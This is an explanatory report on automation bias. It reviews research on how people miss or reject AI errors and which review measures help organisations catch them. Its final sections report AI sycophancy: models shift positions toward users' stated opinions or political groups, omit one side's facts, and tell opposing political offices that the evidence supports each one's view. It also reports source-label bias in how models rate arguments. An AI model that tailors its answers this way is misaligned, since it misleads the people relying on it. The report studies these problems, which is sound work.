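Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a person who relied on the AI perfectly would get 1 on each. Suppose a researcher at the charity judges whether each of 100 claims has support in its source, and an AI tool gives a second opinion.

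| First judgements | Claims | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 |

The researcher alone would have been right on 75 claims (65 + 10) and the AI alone on 85 (65 + 20). Together they are right on 86, so a manager who sees only the totals would conclude that the arrangement works. The researcher's relative AI reliance is excellent, at 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9, but her relative self-reliance is only 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. On seven claims she had the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one, so she could have avoided half of the 14 errors.

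A more suspicious colleague might switch on only 12 of the 20 claims and keep his answer on eight of the ten. He would score 65 + 12 + 8 = 85, almost the same total, but he mostly errs by refusing good corrections. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) makes a similar point with an experiment on 290 people, in which comparable performance concealed different ways of reaching decisions. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were better at accepting the AI's corrections than people who saw explanations without them. They were also worse at keeping their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both effects had wide margins of error.

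Someone with a low score for self-reliance may still have behaved reasonably. If the researcher could not tell which of the 30 disagreements the AI had got wrong, her best policy would be to follow it on all 30, because it was right on 20. She would then score 85 overall and zero for self-reliance. She over-relies on the AI only to the extent that she ignores reasons she had for her first answer.

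The measures also leave out the five claims that both got wrong, although the charity is responsible for those too. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the measures need an initial judgement for comparison. In ordinary work, the AI's answer usually comes first and nobody records what the person would have thought without it. People who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may well defend their own view more firmly. If so, these experiments understate over-reliance in an office.

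### Which errors people miss

The large experiment closest to everyday research work is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

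Participants judged about two-thirds of these seven figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored four out of seven, or 57 per cent, so the checking added rather little. How much people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

- They caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as two swapped digits.
- They caught about 77 per cent of figures that came from the wrong cell of the table, for instance from another year.
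- They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

Another table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly.

Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure as wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, a result Beck and colleagues stress in their summary. But they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for those who only had to click. This difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Requiring corrections is still a concern for a charity that publishes figures, because printing a false figure does it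 more harm than rechecking a correct one.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was so small. It also didn't matter whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so it does not show that making staff more sceptical would make them more accurate.

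The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so some of the misses may reflect difficult tables. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* includes that comparison for a much easier task. Participants classified images by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, some with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of image. The people with AI help made more errors, almost all of them on that type of image. They could evidently do the task, but the wrong advice misled them.

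How often people override wrong advice varies with the task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode it in 40 per cent of cases when it had no explanation and 37.7 per cent when it had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) summarises research suggesting that people examine an argument less closely if they already agree with its conclusion. This is a particular risk for campaign groups. For example, a charity that expects evictions to be rising may be less likely to question an AI tool that reports a rise.

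### Whether expertise protects people

Online workers have no training in emissions accounting and nothing to lose by getting it wrong, so professionals might do better in their own field.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one.

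When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points away from the correct mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference (1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for AI).

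Monash University's *AI blind spot*, an article about the study, quotes Megalokonomou's explanation for the harsh marks: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers what they thought of the grader only after they had marked the work. On average, teachers also rated the AI system as less able than a human colleague, even when it was strict, which is hard to reconcile with Megalokonomou's explanation.

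Deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for these groups and other teachers overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Even so, the results are no reason to assume that an organisation's keenest AI users will be best at checking AI output.

The 22 per cent is how much larger the remaining error was, not how many fewer teachers corrected the mark. Most of the error was also there when teachers believed a colleague had given the mark, even though they had a list of the correct answers. This suggests that the main problem is starting from somebody else's answer, and that an AI label can make it somewhat worse. A charity that shows its staff an AI tool's score before they read a grant application runs the same risk, and its staff have no list of correct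 answers to help them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

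The trial shows that a course and a free choice about whether to use the AI did not fully protect these physicians, but not how much of the loss was automation bias. The comparison group received good advice on all six cases, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the first group did not get. Separating the two effects would require a third group working without AI. The trial was also small. Its analysis includes 44 participants, although its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

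People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted it, but the agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. A reviewer who says the AI draft did not affect her view may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

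People also make errors of this kind outside the laboratory, even when they have strong reasons to avoid them. Lawyers face sanctions for false citations, and opposing lawyers look for them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that Damien Charlotin's count of court rulings about AI-generated falsehoods has levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period, so the count cannot show how often they miss an error, and some may not have checked for errors at all.

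### Whether people do better with AI than without it

None of this shows that people would do better without AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

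People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated gain was 0.19, though that rests on few results and could be due to chance.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. Adding a person to an AI that outperformed people made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent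 of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer.

These averages describe AI systems from before mid-2023 and should not serve as estimates for current tools. The dependence on relative skill may well last longer. If it does, better AI will improve most users' results, but people will be able to improve on the AI's own answer in fewer tasks. Even where they cannot, an organisation could not hand the task over entirely, because it has to explain its results to others. It would need to choose its checkers for their knowledge of the subject.

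Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, so participants had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. When participants learned the right answers, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and when they didn't, the pair did slightly worse (−0.17). In experiments where the AI also explained its answers, the figures were 0.30 and −0.31.

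None of the experiments varied this feedback at random, and the first two estimates are both compatible with zero, so the effect is promising but unconfirmed. Berger and colleagues also cite Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who object that many experiments give participants no way to identify the right answer, so even a perfectly rational person would fail. This objection weakens the claim that people defer irrationally to AI, but it does little to reassure a think tank, whose staff often have no way to identify the right answer either. An analyst who lets a false figure through usually learns of it only if a reader complains, so she may check AI output for years without finding out how good she is at it.

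### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is also well documented. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

People who are paid to check facts can give an AI system's answers too little weight. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI system's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the system was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done on its own, although they could have matched it by accepting its answer.

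Physicians have made the same mistake. HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy* describes a randomised trial in late 2023 in which some physicians could use a language model alongside their usual resources and others could not. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Evidently, many physicians with access to the model failed to benefit from its abilities.

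*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers rated headlines with this label as slightly less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person.

People can therefore trust AI too little as well as too much. In the emissions experiment, sceptics wrongly rejected more figures and enthusiasts wrongly accepted more. Telling staff to trust AI less could lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. Which error is worse depends on the work. A researcher who doubts a correct figure loses ten minutes looking it up, but if a grants officer wrongly dismisses an AI tool's warning that she has misread an applicant's accounts, the applicant may lose the grant.

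### What applies to analysts and editors

Almost none of this evidence comes from people who write or edit policy reports. The closest study is probably *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), a field experiment in which experts and other volunteers screened proposals for an international competition for social-impact projects. Screeners who saw a language model's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who did not. On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed the model 12 points more often when it gave written reasons than when it gave only a recommendation. Such criteria have no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows that the model influenced the screeners but not that it led them into error.

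Surveys of office workers also point to less effort. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, published a survey of 319 people who described 936 tasks for which they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also said that their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it. These results are self-reported, and the survey did not measure the quality of the work. Reduced effort is sensible when the AI is reliable at a task and the consequences of an error are small.

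Some of the experimental results probably still carry over. Checking figures against a company's table is very similar to what a research officer does with a council's table. She would surely score higher than an online worker, but she too is likely to catch a swapped digit more easily than a figure that uses the wrong definition of an eviction. The teachers' reluctance to move far from a suggested mark probably applies to anyone who scores applications after seeing an AI tool's score. It is harder to say how an editor would handle a 40-page AI-assisted draft in which nobody has marked the claims for her to accept or reject one at a time.

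The experiments also included far more errors than a good tool now makes. More than half of the scored emissions figures were wrong, as were half of the recommendations to one group of physicians and every mark that the teachers saw. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

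A better tool can leave fewer errors in the published report even if the checking gets worse. Suppose one tool gets 18 of the charity's 60 references wrong and the checker catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving about four. If a better tool gets three wrong and the checker, who now expects them all to be right, catches only half, one or two remain. Those remaining errors are probably the hardest to see.

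Direct evidence is scarce mainly because it is difficult to collect. An experiment on over-reliance needs an agreed right answer, which many of an analyst's judgements do not have. It also needs many participants. Beck and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,750, but the recent survey of UK think tanks found only 554 analysts to invite. Longer tasks are also harder to study, and a policy report takes days to check, whereas an emissions table takes about a minute. Organisations could learn something from their own records, but few record what a reviewer changed, and organisations have little reason to publish the errors they missed.

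There is the least evidence on errors of omission. The people who checked emissions figures, the teachers and the physicians all had a suggestion they could compare with something else. Nobody has tested nearly as carefully how often researchers notice that an AI search tool has left out an important study. The cockpit experiments suggest that they will often miss the omission, and they would have to run a second search to discover it, whereas a pilot has a gauge that shows the problem.

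## Measures meant to help reviewers catch errors

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch wrong AI output. Some change when a person sees the AI's answer or what information is shown with it. Others rely on training, a duty to justify decisions, or a second reviewer. Like the experiments on over-reliance, nearly all these tests concern errors of commission.

A measure can seem to work when it has only made people more suspicious of all AI output. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often participants followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

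### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think before continuing. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. With AI, the simplest version requires reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. If the two answers differ, they have a reason to find out why.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 online crowd workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system suggested a replacement and explained it, but it identified the right ingredient to remove in only 75 per cent of cases. One version of the task had no AI. The others showed the suggestion either at once or only after participants had made their own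 decision, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for people with a forcing step. The forcing step raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8 to 27 per cent, compared with 49 per cent of people who had no AI. Across all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference: people with a forcing step were right 57 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at once. People with a forcing step must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain.

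These figures combine the three forcing versions, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment is evidence that interrupting people helps, but not that having them decide first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing versions more complex. On the strictest measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited.

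Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which guided reflection alongside explanations reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

People who are confident in their first answer can also be reluctant to give it up, even when it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an after-the-fact analysis of 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant had disagreed with the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjustment for whether each answer was right.

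*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that most resembles reviewing a report. Its 214 online participants reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as a news summary and a reworked set of council minutes, each with the plan that the AI had followed. In three of the five, the researchers had planted an error in the plan and carried it into the draft. After a first look, one group had to name an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third had to do both, and a fourth only had to click "Proceed".

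Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But people who answered it did significantly better than those who got the what-if question, and not significantly better than those who simply clicked "Proceed". In a fuller analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). That analysis also reverses the finding about which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. As reported, the experiment gives an organisation no good reason to add such questions to its review form.

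Where the answer is short, the housing charity could still use the original idea of having staff reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. A grants officer can score an application before she opens the AI tool's score, though she then has to read all 200 applications, and the tool saves her little time. A reviewer can't write a whole 40-page report just to compare it with the AI's draft. In a quicker but untested version, the reviewer spends ten minutes before opening the draft writing down whether she expects evictions to have risen or fallen and which studies the chapter should cite. This might also reveal an omission, because she would notice if a study she expected was missing.

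### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many AI tools can give reasons for their answers, but reviewers often fail to notice when those reasons are bad. Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *2025 review in AI & Society*, found that explanations tend to make AI more acceptable to people but often fail to reduce automation bias or make decisions more accurate. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence because reading each one critically takes effort.

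Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. Five studies tested this with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay all affected over-reliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze alone. This is plausible, because tracing a suggested route to see whether it crosses a wall is easier than finding a route through a large maze. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that clinicians defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

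Suppose a charity's AI tool reports 1,420 evictions in a borough and adds that the figure reflects rising rents and the closure of a local advice centre. The explanation sounds informed, but it gives the research officer two more claims to check. If the tool instead gives the page, table and row, she can look the number up in a minute. The charity can ask for this at no cost, and if the tool has invented the table, she will find out when she turns to the page.

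The method is less useful for judgements. If a tool ranks one applicant as needier than another, no single row in a table can confirm the ranking. A page number also does not help much if the figure is on that page but counts eviction notices rather than evictions.

### Training and warnings

Training is probably the first measure organisations try, and the results are disappointing. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school students to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1 per cent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary,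 students who had read the text also ignored more of the correct recommendations.

Practice may help people catch errors more than reading does. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some had attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, judged the answer and tried again. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. When the prompt left out important information, the trained pupils accepted it 51.5 per cent of the time, against 66.7 per cent for the others. Among pupils who accepted it, the trained ones were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2 per cent against 27.9). Trained pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher marks.

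The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also did not test whether pupils would check a fact against an outside source, which is most of what a research officer does when reviewing a draft.

The evidence for adults is less encouraging. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when some of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people with greater AI literacy checked more, but found no reliable evidence that this made them less susceptible to an AI system that seemed socially intelligent. In an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission in a simulated flight task, but not errors of omission.

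Warnings take less time than training, but their effects are just as uneven. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a classification task. In the first, participants learned how often the AI was wrong, and in the second they received a general warning. Both groups made fewer errors than people who had no warning. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong advice while the AI was helping them, although they repeated less of its bias when they later worked alone. TRR 318, a German research consortium, describes a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which the AI's advice on images got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

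A warning about the specific errors a tool makes is likely to be more useful than a general warning to distrust it, because reviewers then know what to look for. A small organisation can keep a shared list of the errors its staff have found, such as confusing eviction notices with evictions, and show it to each new reviewer. This takes perhaps an hour a month. Nobody has tested such a list on researchers.

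### Having to justify decisions

People may also check more carefully if they know someone will ask how they did it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who did not.

The same measure made no significant difference in the simulator study with professional airline pilots, who were told that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel more responsible.

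Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think harder when they are told, before they decide, that they must justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. When they know that person's views, they tend to adopt them. A director who has already told the press that evictions are soaring is therefore the wrong person to question the reviewer. A trustee with no stake in the result could tell the reviewer at the start that he will pick three figures and ask how she checked each of them, which would take him about half an hour.

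Financial incentives are not an obvious substitute for this. The small bonus in the emissions experiment made no clear difference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study with an AI system that was usually wrong. Among people using the AI, payment for accuracy raised the share of right answers from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without the AI got 27 per cent right.

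### Planting known errors

None of these measures shows how many errors an organisation's own reviewers miss. One way to find out is to plant errors in the work they review. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts.

Planting errors in a draft lets an organisation estimate how many genuine errors a checker has missed. Suppose a colleague alters six claims in the charity's report before the checker sees it, and she finds four of them along with nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, she catches two-thirds of them, so the draft contained 13 or 14 genuine errors and four or five are still there. Software engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s.

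One report gives only a very rough estimate of the share of errors a checker catches. Catching four out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent. Catching 20 out of 30 over five reports narrows the range to between 47 and 83 per cent. The type of error also matters, because people catch swapped digits far more easily than errors of definition. A test made up of swapped digits would therefore overstate the checker's ability.

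Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and feedback on each. It is uncertain whether this carries over to reviewing reports. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors to compare review questions, and did not test whether planting them improves reviewing.

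Planting errors for checkers to find takes a small charity perhaps two hours per report. A planted error could end up in print, so whoever plants the errors should keep a list and a clean copy, and confirm that every error is gone before publication. The charity should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when. A checker who finds one without knowing about the practice may reasonably feel that her colleagues tried to trick her.

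### A second reviewer

Two checkers may miss as many errors as one careful checker if each relies on the other. If they work independently and each misses 30 per cent of errors, together they miss only 9 per cent. But if the first checks less carefully because a colleague will review the report after her, she might miss 50 per cent. If the second also relaxes because a colleague has already checked the report, he might miss 60 per cent of the errors that remain. Together they would then miss 30 per cent, the same as one careful checker.

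Even two people who do not rely on each other may rely on the same AI draft. In the 2000 experiment on training, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared people working alone with two-person crews, in which both members watched the same automated aid. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

A more experienced second reviewer should help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good tool's would be, but the study still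 gives reason to doubt that a senior colleague will catch everything a junior one missed.

Some organisations will want to use a second AI tool instead, but false information can mislead it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from another program, some of them false. When a note falsely stated that the code contained a safety check, the models' detection rate for real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Telling the models to doubt the notes did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance.

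Code is different from a housing report, but the charity can easily avoid the same risk by giving the second checker, human or AI, the claims and their sources without the first checker's note that everything is fine. Giving the two checkers different jobs also makes them less likely to miss the same errors. One can compare the figures with their sources while the other, who knows housing, looks for wrong definitions and missing studies.

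A second full check of the 60 references would take another 15 hours, while checking a random sample of 12 would take three. If six of the 60 are still wrong, the sample has about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Finding one error would be reason enough to check the rest.

### Making the work bearable

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but real reviewers have to stay attentive for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's behaviour.

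The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive, "boring" and "tedious", and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In week nine, the researchers changed the assistant in line with the tutors' comments. They also added software features that let tutors filter conversations, save some for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. Tutors liked filtering and sharing best. All but one felt more competent at the task afterwards, but most still doubted that their reviews made a difference.

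Eight people used the new version for about three weeks, but Faas and colleagues did not measure whether these users caught more errors. The filter might have made them miss some errors, because tutors used it to choose the most stimulating conversations, and dull conversations can also contain errors.

The tutors contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that software cannot set this standard and that someone in charge has to do it. The charity's reviewers also need someone to decide, for example, whether "evictions have doubled" counts as an error when the rise was 92 per cent. Writing down a page of such rules takes very little effort, and so does telling reviewers what became of their corrections.

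### How the measures compare

The table ranks the measures by strength of evidence, strongest first. The ranking is a matter of judgement, since none of the measures has strong evidence from people who review policy reports.

| Measure | Evidence that it helps people catch errors | Tested on | Cost to a small organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are quick to check | Moderate | Online participants solving mazes; related findings in medicine | Very low |
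| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Moderate when the AI is wrong, but no overall gain | Crowd workers and medical tasks only | Low for one figure, high for 200 applications |
| Having to justify decisions | Mixed | Students (it helped) and airline pilots (it did not) | Low |
| Warnings about AI errors | Mixed | Participants in simple classification tasks | Very low |
| Training | Mixed, better for practice than for reading | School pupils, students in simulated flight, physicians | Two to 20 hours per person |
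| Planted errors | Useful for measuring; unproven as a remedy | Image searches, not reports | About two hours per report |
| A second reviewer | Weak when both see the same AI output | Students in simulated flight | Three to 15 hours per report |
| More interesting review work | Very weak, with no count of errors caught | Eight university tutors | Low to moderate |
| Reflection questions after reading a draft | None that is reliable | Crowd workers only | A few minutes per draft |

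## How AI influences the question and the argument

Framing influence is the effect of AI output on the choice of which problem to address, whose interests to take into account and which options to consider. The measures in the previous section help a reviewer find wrong claims, but they do little when every claim is right and nobody in the organisation made these choices.

*Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026), a set of guidelines from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce urban traffic congestion. One answer recommends congestion pricing, because charging drivers cuts peak traffic by 15 to 25 per cent and raises money for public transport. Another recommends expanding public transport, because it serves people on all incomes and lowers emissions. Both answers are defensible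 on the facts, but "best" means most efficient in the first and fairest in the second. Someone checking a brief in favour of pricing could confirm the 15 to 25 per cent figure and approve the brief without noticing that nobody had considered who would pay.

The housing charity takes the same risk when it asks a chatbot how to reduce evictions. An answer that recommends emergency loans frames eviction as a problem of household budgets, while one that recommends legal aid frames it as a problem of tenants who face landlords' lawyers without one of their own. All 60 references could be sound in either report, so checking them would not reveal how the chatbot's answer had shaped the definition of the problem.

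### Leaning towards the user's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's stated or implied views, which sometimes leads it to get facts wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7 per cent of the time on average. A checker can catch such errors by looking up the answer. On policy questions, sycophancy is harder to see because it may change only the emphasis or what the answer leaves out.

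*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 13 models and 450 American policy dilemmas. Each model gave its opinion on a short news item that contained evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts also included the user's opinion, a description of the user's political group, or both. A panel of three language models judged the answers.

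| What the model knew about the user | Answers that treated one position as the only defensible one | Answers that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

A campaign group gives a chatbot both kinds of information when it pastes its mission statement into the settings and argues its case in the prompt. Its staff may not notice how this affects the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

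The percentages depend on ratings by a panel of language models. When people rated the political leaning of 100 answers, their scores agreed only moderately with the panel's (a correlation of 0.63). The tested models also differed a good deal in how they responded to users. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, moved away from the user's stated opinion, although it was among the models that responded most to the user's political group.

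AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, the research behind the guidelines, shows how sycophancy could affect a briefing. The researchers asked a model to answer two emails from German politicians' offices that asked which position on AI regulation the evidence most strongly supports. The model wrote to the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the centre-right office that it favoured caution, giving its confidence as medium in both replies. The test did not isolate the effect of changing the addressee, because the emails also expressed opposite worries and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Similar changes had no such effect in some of AlgorithmWatch's other tests.

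### Judging an argument by its source

Source-label bias means rating the same argument differently, without good reason, depending on who supposedly made it. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) summarises his preregistered study of six AI systems, which produced 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the prompt named College Republicans instead. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two names.

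A simple preference for one organisation therefore does not explain the model's ratings. The model may have rated the security argument lower because an anti-war group would be unlikely to make it, though Loi did not test that explanation separately. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stayed below his reference level for a notable effect on every pair he tested.

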